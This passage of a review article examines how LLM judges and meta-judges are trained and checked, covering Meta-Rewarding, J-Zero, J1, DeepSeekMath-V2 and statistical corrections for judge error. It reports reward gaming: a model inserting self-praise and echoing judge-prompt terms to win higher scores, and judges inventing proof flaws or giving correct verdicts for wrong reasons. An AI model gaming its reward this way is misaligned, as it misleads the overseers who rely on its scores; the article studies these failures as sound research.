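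The Arena-Hard results are weaker evidence for training the judge. Of Meta-Rewarding's 8.5-point gain, 3.6 points came from the judging examples, before the loop began. Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% (interval 26.8 to 31.2) and Self-Rewarding at 27.3% (25.3 to 29.5), so the intervals overlap, and Self-Rewarding was ahead after round 3.

The two benchmarks also give different results for the final model. It scored above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate against that version on Arena-Hard was only 29.1%. Arena-Hard's harder prompts may explain the difference, but a developer who saw only the AlpacaEval result could easily conclude that an 8-billion-parameter model had overtaken GPT-4.

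Wu and colleagues sorted the AlpacaEval prompts into 18 subjects and found that the model had improved in 17, though only slightly in mathematics and travel. On MT-Bench, its score for first answers rose from 8.32 to 8.74 out of ten, while its score for follow-ups fell from 7.91 to 7.84. Self-Rewarding ended at 8.38 for first answers and 7.68 for follow-ups. GPT-4 models did the scoring on all three benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues, unlike Yuan and colleagues, reported no human ratings of the answers.

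### Did the judge improve?

Wu and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. In the first test, the model ranked seven answers by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 Turbo then chose between the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. In the second, the model scored 170 pairs of answers on which GPT-4 Turbo had given the same verdict whichever answer came first. In the third, it ranked answers from Open Assistant that people had already ranked. The table gives agreement, with ties counted as half in the two GPT-4 tests. SR means Self-Rewarding and MR means Meta-Rewarding.

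| Stage | Pairs the model chose, SR | Pairs the model chose, MR | Pairs GPT-4 chose, SR | Pairs GPT-4 chose, MR | Human rankings, SR | Human rankings, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After judging examples | 61.7% | 61.7% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 55.2% | 60.1% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 54.9% | 61.6% | 52.7% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 61.1% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
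| Round 4 | 64.4% | 64.5% | 53.0% | 57.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The researchers emphasise the results after round 2, when Meta-Rewarding had its largest lead over Self-Rewarding on the pairs the models chose themselves. But its agreement at that point was 61.6%, no higher than the 61.7% measured before the loop. Training the judge had prevented the decline seen in Self-Rewarding but had not improved the judge. Agreement then rose in rounds 3 and 4, when neither run trained its judge, and the two runs finished level. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that judging stagnates when only the actor trains.

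That test has another weakness. Each model selects its own pairs, so a model that picks answers with an obvious difference in quality gets an easier test. The GPT-4-chosen pairs are the same for every model, and Meta-Rewarding scored higher on them, 57.4% to 53.0%, a difference of about eight of the 170 pairs. Both scores are close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

The judge's agreement with people reached 66.6% after round 2, then fell to 63.0%, almost exactly where it started. Spearman's correlation similarly rose from 0.321 to 0.382, then fell to 0.326. Meta-Rewarding still ended slightly above Self-Rewarding, but the test set has only 190 prompts and the results fluctuated, with a five-point drop in round 1 and a nine-point rise in round 2.

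The published version mentions a "notable increase in correlation with human judgement" but not its reversal. The 2024 version, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, adds that the improvement "is not sustained over later training iterations" and lists as a limitation that the judge improved little at evaluating answers the model had not written. The published version omits both remarks but keeps the numbers in its appendix. The researchers' explanation is that the model trained on judging its own answers, which increasingly differed from the human-written ones in the test. That is plausible, but the test provided the only human labels in the evaluation.

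### How the meta-judge drifted

Wu and colleagues also recorded which judgments the meta-judge preferred. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in round 1 and 97.7% of the time in round 2, after a single round of training. Position bias grew as well. When the scores were equal, the meta-judge chose the judgment shown first 47.8% of the time in round 1 and 87.8% of the time in round 2.

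By round 2, a simple program could have made nearly the same choices as the meta-judge by picking the judgment with the higher score, or the first judgment if the scores were equal. The position weights offset much of the preference for the first judgment but not the preference for higher scores, so the training pairs mostly taught the judge to give higher scores.

The basil example shows how this could make a judge worse. Suppose ten judgments give the answer full marks and one gives it a 2 because the watering advice would drown the plant. The disagreement makes this answer a likely choice for judge training. A meta-judge that favours high scores would mark the one careful judgment as rejected, and DPO would make similar judgments less likely.

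The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five in two rounds. The rise alone would do no harm, because the preference pairs depend only on differences between scores, but the scores also bunched together near the maximum, where differences are harder to detect. The judge began to give marks such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric awards whole points. In the 2024 version, the researchers considered this an advantage because fractions help to separate good answers. In both versions, they concede that the shift towards high scores made the judge worse at telling answers apart, and that position bias hindered further improvement in round 3. This is presumably why they trained the judge only twice. They suggest using a more detailed scoring system or having the judge compare answers directly.

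### Can a model check its own judgments?

Wu and colleagues measured the meta-judge's value by its effects on the judge and the actor. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) tested a meta-judge directly on JudgeBench's 350 pairs of answers. A judge gave a verdict on each pair, a meta-judge scored the verdicts and their explanations, and the researchers kept the judgments with high scores. If the meta-judge works, those judgments should be correct more often than the full set.

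With Llama-3.1-8B as both judge and meta-judge, the share of correct judgments rose only from 50.3% to 51.8%. When GPT-4o checked the same judgments, the share rose to 67.8%. The small model was guessing as a judge, and it was no better at recognising which of its guesses were right. It is closely related to the model that Wu and colleagues trained, but JudgeBench is much harder than their everyday prompts, and Li and colleagues adapted the method to filter judgments instead of ranking them.

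A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, did better as both judge and meta-judge, raising the share of correct judgments from 61.7% to 68.9%. GPT-4o checked the same judgments with a short rubric and reached only 65.7%, so the meta-judge doesn't always need to be a better model than the judge. GPT-4o-mini's checks raised the share from 62.3% to 73.7% on knowledge questions but lowered it from 78.6% to 71.4% in maths. Several models working together did best, raising the overall share to about 77%.

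The wider literature is still small. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), compares four main projects, none of which repeats the Meta-Rewarding experiment. In one of them, Trivedi and colleagues built preference pairs of judgments from known correct scores, majority votes or a meta-judge's choices, and found that training on them improved both the scores and the explanations. Silva and colleagues are optimistic about meta-judging as an addition to other checks. But they conclude that stacking several layers of model judges has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent rather than true.

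### Giving the meta-judge a reference

Two projects from 2026 address this by giving the meta-judge something to compare a judgment with. Both train judges with reinforcement learning, which normally rewards a judge for picking the right answer out of two, something it can often do by luck or for a bad reason.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba collected 49 judgments and labelled whether the criticisms in each were sound. As a meta-judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% of the judgments correctly without help, and 92% when it could compare their main points with a critique written by a person. With the same help, GPT-5-mini improved from 49% to 86%. These differences are large, though the sample is very small.

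Human critiques are expensive, so the Alibaba team trained a separate meta reward model to predict how well a judgment would match one. The judge received a point for a correct verdict and a bonus if the meta reward model scored its reasons highly. When the researchers trained the meta reward model once and froze it, its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it by comparing the judge's latest output with human critiques. Wu and colleagues did not use human critiques to correct their meta-judge in this way.

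The extra signal modestly improved a 7-billion-parameter judge, raising its average score across seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.) The effect on an actor was larger. Wang and colleagues trained two actors, one with each judge, and had four other models compare the two actors' answers on Arena-Hard's second version. The actor trained with the better judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, although its answers were shorter during training.

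In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges are right for the wrong reason. In one illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict, in some cases from human reviews, and check whether the judge's explanation included the decisive point. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, GPT-5 without step-by-step reasoning missed the decisive point in 20.5% of its correct verdicts, and the open model Qwen3-14B missed it in 40.0%. Some of these explanations may have been valid alternatives to Gemini's, so the figures could be too high.

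Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts alone made this problem worse. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with poor reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues then rewarded the judge only if a meta-judge also approved its reasons. Accuracy reached 76.3%, and the share with poor reasons fell to 29.2%.

They used the different judges to train the same actor, Qwen3-8B, whose average score on eight benchmarks was 53.9 before training.

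| How the judge was prepared | Actor's average, 8B judge | Actor's average, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewards for correct verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewards for correct verdicts with good reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The untrained 8B judge is a frozen copy of the actor's starting model, so that run is a form of self-judging. Training the judge on verdicts alone did not help the actor, but training it on both verdicts and reasons added 1.6 points. The actor's improvement therefore seems to depend more on how the judge is trained than on whether it is trained.

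The averages combine gains on some benchmarks with losses on others. The best actor improved greatly on the three benchmarks that rely on model judges, with its score on the second version of Arena-Hard rising from 26.5 to 60.2. It scored slightly lower than before training on all five tests with checkable answers, which cover maths, science, coding and following precise instructions. Lai and colleagues attribute such losses to a known trade-off between preference training and reasoning ability. The better judge reduced the losses but did not prevent them.

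### Meta-judges for mathematical proofs

Judging proofs is a more promising use, because a claimed error is either there or not. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was higher the closer the judge's score was to one given by mathematicians. But the judge could invent the flaws in a bad proof and still get the full reward if its low score matched the mathematicians' score.

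The researchers therefore had experts grade a set of the judge's analyses and trained a meta-judge to predict those grades. They multiplied its grade into the judge's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

A judgment with a correct score but invented flaws now earns no reward if the meta-judge gives its analysis a 0. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The same meta-judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the judge may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular meta-judge scores highly.

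Shao and colleagues also offer a reason why judging a judgment can be easier than judging an answer. Finding a subtle error in a long proof is hard, but checking an error that someone has already pointed out is much simpler. They used this to label new proofs automatically:

1. The judge analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-judge checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the flaw is real.
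3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass the check, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets full marks. Unclear cases go to an expert or are thrown away.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely, and its labels matched expert opinion well in spot checks. This is close to what Wu and colleagues hoped for, except that experts had first taught both the judge and the meta-judge. Judgments of everyday chat may be harder to check this way, because two judgments of a travel post can differ in taste without either containing an error.

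The work also supports their claim that acting and judging are separate skills. When the researchers asked a proof-writing model to assess its own proof, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained judge could easily find flaws. They then rewarded the model for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs. The final model writes and checks proofs by itself, and expert graders gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. That score reflects the whole system, including a lot of computing power, so we can't tell from it how much the meta-judge contributed.

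Later projects have adopted parts of the method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a model for olympiad problems that learned from examples of meta-judging but doesn't use a meta-judge when it solves problems. Newer judges also still often give bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models checked proofs in advanced mathematics. Their average balanced F1, a score that accounts for both valid and invalid proofs, fell by 9.0 points when they also had to identify the right errors. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1 out of 100.

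Developers now routinely train judges, as Wu and colleagues recommended, but seldom on the judges' assessments of their own judgments. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method is reinforcement learning that rewards a judge when its verdict matches a trusted label, whatever reasons it gives. The judge in *J-Zero* (2026) adapts as its actor improves, but it became only slightly better on an independent test.

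## The view that a judge must learn from labels it did not produce

Meta-Rewarding trained its judge on verdicts from the same model, and those verdicts drifted towards high scores. More cautious researchers think a judge needs labels from another source, though not necessarily from new human votes. One option is to ask a model for one good answer and one deliberately spoiled answer, so the better one is known before a judge reads either. Another is to check answers without the judge, such as by running code or comparing a maths answer with the known solution.

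*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) directly tests how much the source of a judge's labels matters. The researchers needed a judge to assess models they were training to play Freeciv, a long strategy game. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter judge on the same 3,592 pairs from recorded games. One copy learned from how the games turned out, and the other from GPT-5.6-sol's opinion of each pair. On ordinary new pairs, the judge trained on outcomes was right 85.9% of the time, and the other 76.3%. On "trap" pairs, presumably those where the more attractive option leads to a worse result, the figures were 61.0% and 39.1%.

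GPT-5.6-sol had labelled only 48.9% of the trap pairs correctly, so its labels on those pairs were no better than chance. Each judge had only one training run, and the confidence intervals for the trap pairs just touch. The intervals do not overlap at each judge's best checkpoint (69.2% and 44.4%).

Most requests to a chat model don't end with a score the way a game does. In August 2026, researchers at KAIST and Google DeepMind proposed *J-Zero*, which tries to produce, for open-ended requests too, pairs of responses in which the better one is known.

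### J-Zero's three roles

J-Zero needs no collection of prompts or answers. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger and the Solver start as copies of the same model, either Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base. The Judge is a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters. One round goes as follows:

1. The Challenger practises writing tasks. Its reward is higher when the Judge gives the Solver's answers low scores, and lower when a task resembles others in the same batch.
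2. The program collects new tasks from the Challenger and keeps those on which the scores of the Solver's answers vary most. A task that the Solver always answers equally well gives it nothing to learn from.
3. The Solver writes several answers to each of these tasks, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. The Judge trains on pairs of answers to tasks held back from the Solver's training.

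The fourth step is the new part. The researchers argue that a frozen Judge limits the whole loop, because its scores stop guiding the Solver once the Solver has learned every distinction the Judge can make. But training the Judge on labels based on its own scores could reinforce its biases, so the researchers wanted labels that don't depend on those scores.

### Two kinds of pair with an assumed order

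In a role pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to its own task. The Solver and the Challenger began as the same model, but only the Solver has trained to answer well.

In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits a task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the one the Solver writes in a single attempt. These pairs are meant to show the Judge better answers than the Solver can yet write in a single attempt, so that the Judge can recognise such answers once the Solver can produce them.

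One of the researchers' examples asks for a marketing plan for a three-month-old coffee shop, including the opening of a second location after six months. The Challenger split the task into the shop's selling point, audience, pricing, social media and local partnerships, none of which covers the second location. Unless the Challenger filled this gap when it combined the parts, a one-shot answer could easily have been better.

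The Judge learns from both kinds of pair with the Bradley–Terry loss that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_J(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(J_\phi(x,y^+) - J_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

- $J_\phi(x,y)$ is the Judge's score for answer $y$ to task $x$, and $\phi$ stands for the Judge's parameters.
- $y^+$ is the answer assumed to be better, and $y^-$ the one assumed to be worse.
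- $\sigma$ is the same curve as in DPO's loss.

If the Judge scores one answer 0.5 higher than another, the loss is 0.47 when the pair's construction marks that answer as better and 0.97 when it marks the other one as better. The pair changes the Judge's parameters more in the second case, so a wrong label does the most damage when the Judge had already ranked the answers correctly.

### How often the assumed order is right

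To find out how many labels were wrong, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in the pairs from each round, in both orders. They left out ties.

In round 1, Claude agreed with the assumed order for 87.9% of role pairs. This later fell to about 66%, which the researchers attribute to harder tasks that neither the Solver nor the Challenger could answer well. Agreement was much lower at first for subtask pairs, where Claude preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of pairs in round 1 and in fewer than half until round 4. Splitting up a task helps only if the Solver can handle the parts, which it could not do at first. In later rounds, Claude preferred the combined answer in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs.

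The researchers see the two kinds of pair as complementary, since one is reliable early and the other late. But the Judge trained on equal numbers of both from the start. If ties were about equally common in each, only about 55% of the decisive pairs in round 1 were in the right order. The order rested on an assumption about how the models would behave, which was mostly false for the subtask pairs at first. An obvious remedy would be to leave out the subtask pairs until an outside check shows that they are reliable.

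### What training the Judge adds

The researchers report that, across the two model sizes, J-Zero beats R-Zero, the stronger of two earlier methods, by an average of 4.2 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. R-Zero rewards the answer that most of the Solver's attempts agree on. The other method, G-Zero, has no judge and builds preference pairs with the help of hints from the Challenger. The table gives the average scores for the 4-billion-parameter model.

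| Method | Checkable answers | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined. J-Zero was still improving in round 10, the last round run. A version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge performed about as well for three rounds and then levelled off.

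The frozen-Judge run is the fairest comparison with R-Zero and G-Zero, because they had no reward model to learn from. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came without training the Judge, since this run achieved 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable answers and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended requests. Training the Judge seems to have added the remaining 1.7 and 4.4 points.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Judge, and training it helped again, by 0.6 and 2.8 points. The small frozen Judge led to a better result on open-ended requests than the large frozen one, 19.6 against 16.4, although the large one is much more accurate on tests of reward models. This unexplained 3.2-point gap is not much smaller than the 4.4 points credited to training the large Judge. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of either difference is due to chance.

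About two-thirds of the gain in the open-ended average also comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. The win rate on difficult prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard rose only from 2.5% to 4.8%. Model judges scored all the open-ended benchmarks, so the results on checkable answers are better evidence that the Solver became more capable. The trained Judge made less difference to those results.

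Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less than the Qwen models, gaining 1.9 points on checkable answers and 0.3 on open-ended requests. Meta had already trained it to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models had no such training. Some of the Qwen models' large gains may therefore have come from learning to behave like a chat assistant, which they could have learned from any reasonable judge.

The Judge itself improved on RM-Bench, a test in which one of two similar answers contains a subtle flaw. Its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% overall, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hard pairs, where the flawed answer is more elaborate. This improvement is useful because an actor in training can exploit a judge that rewards polish.

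### The human data behind "zero data"

J-Zero's Judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an off-the-shelf reward model that already contains a great deal of information about human preferences. The researchers describe J-Zero as starting from "zero data", but this is true only of the tasks and answers.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million in public collections. They started with 80,000 pairs, part of which people checked by hand. The annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before deciding. Over eight rounds, the researchers used the checked pairs to find the reward model's mistakes, then looked for pairs like the ones it got wrong to label next. Language models did much of that labelling, with human-checked examples in their prompts. A reward model trained only on human-checked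 pairs then helped filter the remaining millions without further human work.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the human annotators contributed. In one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who followed the full checking procedure improved the score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method "relies heavily on human annotation", although they could not afford to try the strongest reasoning models as labellers.

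J-Zero therefore shows that a judge already trained on many human labels can keep improving for a while without new ones. The paper leaves for future work a version in which one language model plays all three roles. That version would be closer to Self-Rewarding and would show whether the method can work without a reward model like Skywork's.

### Making a worse answer on purpose

An earlier paper, *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), trained a judge that writes out its reasons, using pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. It started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 20,582 reasoning prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. For each prompt, another open model, Mixtral, wrote a normal answer. Mixtral then changed the prompt slightly and wrote a good answer to the changed version, which served as the worse answer to the original.

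If the prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors, for example, the changed version might ask how to keep cut basil fresh. An answer about wrapping the stems in damp paper could be accurate and well written but useless to someone with a potted plant. To reject it, a judge has to detect that it answers the wrong question. Asking the model for a bad answer worked less well. A judge trained on such answers scored 80.7 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known verdicts, compared with 83.8 for the altered-prompt method.

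The judge then tried each pair up to 15 times. The researchers kept one judgment that picked the right answer, along with its reasoning, and discarded the pair if every attempt was wrong. They fine-tuned the original Llama model on the kept judgments and used the resulting model to judge the pairs again in the next round. As the judge improved, it could judge harder pairs correctly, which then entered the training data.

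| Test | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 88.3 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.9 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Agreement with HelpSteer2's human ratings | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Agreement with people on MT-Bench, without ties | 77.8% | 78.9% |

The first round of training, which used judgments written by Mixtral, brought 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench. The later gains came from training the judge on its own reasoning where it had reached the known verdict. Training the same way on pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human ratings, produced a best score of 87.0. Wang and colleagues therefore got slightly better results with artificial pairs than with human-rated ones, at least on this test.

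Results on MT-Bench barely changed, but its human raters disagree with each other too much for the results to improve by more than a little. HelpSteer2 is better evidence that the training brought the judge closer to human ratings. The gain on RewardBench is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Liu and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results on seven newer tests.

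Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting model that already judges reasonably well and roughly shares people's preferences. Earlier human feedback helped produce that model, as in J-Zero.

### Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts

Self-Taught Evaluators learn by copying successful judgments. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. About 17,000 pairs came from ordinary requests, with the worse answer generated from an altered prompt. The other 5,000 came from maths problems, with one answer that reached the known solution and one that did not.

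The judges earned 1 point for choosing the right answer and nothing otherwise. Deducting points for wrong verdicts, or adding some for correct formatting, did not help overall. During training, the judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the two responses, much as Zheng and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to do.

The table compares the judges with the models they started from. The correctness test uses questions with checkable answers, and the preference test uses about 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

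| Judge | Correctness, before and after | Human preference, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 54.7% → 59.2% | 56.4% → 60.3% |
| Llama 70B | 65.7% → 72.9% | 65.9% → 66.3% |

The large judge became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people like. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with DPO on the same pairs, shows the same pattern, scoring 70.2% on correctness and 65.6% on preference. The most likely reason is that the training pairs contrast a right solution with a wrong one, or a relevant answer with an irrelevant one, so a judge can't learn from them which of two good travel posts people would rather read.

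Other models do better on the same votes, so disagreement among voters doesn't explain the plateau. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 matched 77.3% of them, 11 points more than J1's 70-billion-parameter judge. It also did better on correctness, at 83.4%. Skywork's training data was over a thousand times larger and may include other Arena votes, so human checking is not the only possible cause of the gap. But the comparison shows there was a lot left to learn about human preferences.

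Whitehouse and colleagues also used known verdicts to reduce position bias. The untrained 8B model changed its verdict on 44.1% of the correctness pairs when the answers swapped places. Training on both orders reduced this to 36.8%, and giving the point only if the judge was right in both orders reduced it to 28.7%.

A judge that scores one answer at a time was more successful. Nobody had to supply correct scores, because the judge was rewarded if it gave the better answer of a pair the higher score. The 8B version gave both answers the same score in only 9.4% of cases. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly, while the best pairwise version chose the better answer in 43.9% of pairs regardless of which answer was shown first. A self-judging loop usually scores answers one at a time, so this kind of judge would fit into it easily.

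Tests with known results suit some fields better than others. *JURIST* (2026) describes judges that learn to choose between candidate programs, with the right choice established by running the programs on test cases. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) extends the idea to questions without labels. Its judge is trained on labelled questions about images and then frozen. The judge's scores then serve as the reward while the actor trains on new, unlabelled questions. The actor also improved on benchmarks that were not used to train the judge, so the judge had learned more than the answers to its own training questions.

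### How developers combine judges with outside checks

Developers of large models usually combine a judge with outside checks, using the checks where an answer can be tested and the judge for the rest. Kimi describes such a system for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025. On tasks such as writing a research report, the model grades its own answers against a rubric. For maths and coding, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, the reward comes from known solutions or unit tests instead.

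Moonshot also uses the model's new attempts at checkable tasks to keep the critic up to date. It hopes that a critic that gets better at recognising correct code will also get better at grading reports. J1's results give some reason to doubt this, since its large judge improved at judging checkable tasks without getting much closer to human preferences.

A judge can also help where an answer is checkable, by ranking the correct attempts. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound recordings, adds two rewards together:

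$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \cdot R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

The outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is right. For the self-critique reward, the model compares its own lines of reasoning in pairs, and each one's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting as half. Two correct answers with reasoning of different quality therefore get different rewards. The researchers set the weight on the self-critique reward, $\alpha$, to 1. If a correct answer also earns 1 point, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets the same total reward as a correct answer that loses every one, so a smaller weight might be safer.

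*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes in more detail what can go wrong. The model simulates computer environments, for example by predicting what a terminal will print after a command. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives it full marks or zero. The team mixes the judge's scores and the program's checks at a ratio of 9 to 1.

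During training, the model learned to insert self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt. The judge gave these predictions higher scores. Praise doesn't affect the program's checks, and the team credits them with keeping the reward anchored. But the team also required the judge to match predictable content exactly, and stopped showing it the model's reasoning, so that it saw only the final prediction. Because of these other changes, we can't tell how much the checks contributed, or whether 10% is enough.

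The team also tried rewarding the model based on whether the judge rated its prediction as plausibly coming from a real environment, but the model barely learned. Once a prediction was nearly identical to the real output, the judge had no sound basis for calling either one fake, so its verdicts became noise.

Adding outside checks doesn't always make up for a poor judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained on 98,327 pairs of answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the answers and a third chose the better one in each pair. The developers had not compared the judge with the preferences of people who speak these languages. An actor trained with this judge began to wrap short factual answers in full sentences, which lowered its score on tests that expect only the fact. The developers then tried mixing 70% judged prompts with 30%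 that had a right-or-wrong check, but that failed too.

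## The view that human labels remain necessary

The developers of the Indian-language judge had never compared it with people, so they could not know how often it was wrong. The most sceptical researchers think this comparison is always necessary. They argue on statistical grounds that a judge's scores show how good a model is only if the judge's error rate is known, and measuring that rate requires human labels or an answer key. Once those labels are available, a judge can reduce the number of further labels needed, but often by no more than half.

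### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If a share $\theta$ of a model's answers is good, the judge's pass rate $P$ is

$$P = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

A model with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 66%, and one with 90% good answers gets 84%, so the judge overrates the first and underrates the second. Solving for $\theta$ recovers the true rate:

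$$\theta = \frac{P - 0.3}{0.6}$$

Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. A developer who only wants to rank models doesn't need it if the judge has the same error rates for every model, because the pass rate then rises with the true rate. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ. In the example below, the judge accepts 60% of model B's bad answers, which are more polished than model A's.

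| Model | Good answers | Judge accepts, of good answers | Judge accepts, of bad answers | Pass rate | Corrected with 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% | 80% |

The judge ranks B first, although A is better. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on A widens B's false lead from six points to ten, because the correction divides by 0.6, which magnifies any error. The judge would rank B above A if it accepted more than 45% of B's bad answers.

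Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used to grade two better models. Both models get the same 80 right, and of the remaining 20, the first gets five right and the second gets 15. The first model scores 95%, because it matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 questions that both got wrong. The second scores only 85%, because its 15 correct answers on the remaining questions count as mistakes. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues graded the ten best models on MMLU against Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, and the ranking changed considerably.

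Frequent errors do less harm if they don't depend on which model is being judged. A simulated judge that gave the right label only 60% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong one, ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly. This helps explain why benchmarks like Arena-Hard can reproduce human rankings with a judge that gets many individual verdicts wrong. But checking whether a judge's errors depend on the model requires human labels for each model.

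A single agreement figure doesn't show how often a judge catches unsafe outputs. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge that checks 100 medical notes written by a model. It misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90% of them, but if only five are unsafe, it catches none. Similarly, in an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, the judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when they had to choose between pass and fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

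Error rates also depend on the judge's prompt. In an audit of three commercial tools that write medical notes, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Error rates measured with one prompt may therefore be useless for another.

Correcting for a known bias, as length control does, also depends on human labels. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a judge for length helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't favour longer answers. The same correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries in SummEval, where people had given longer summaries higher scores. Without the human scores, a developer could not have known whether the correction would help.

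### Prediction-powered inference

A safer method than borrowing error rates from another model is to measure the judge's average error on the model under test. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

1. The judge scores a large number of answers, $N$.
2. People label a smaller random sample of $n$ answers, and the judge scores those too.
3. The estimate is the judge's average on the large set plus the average difference between human and judge on the small one.

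If $h$ is a human label and $j$ a judge's score, each 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{large set}} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{small set}} (h_i - j_i)$$

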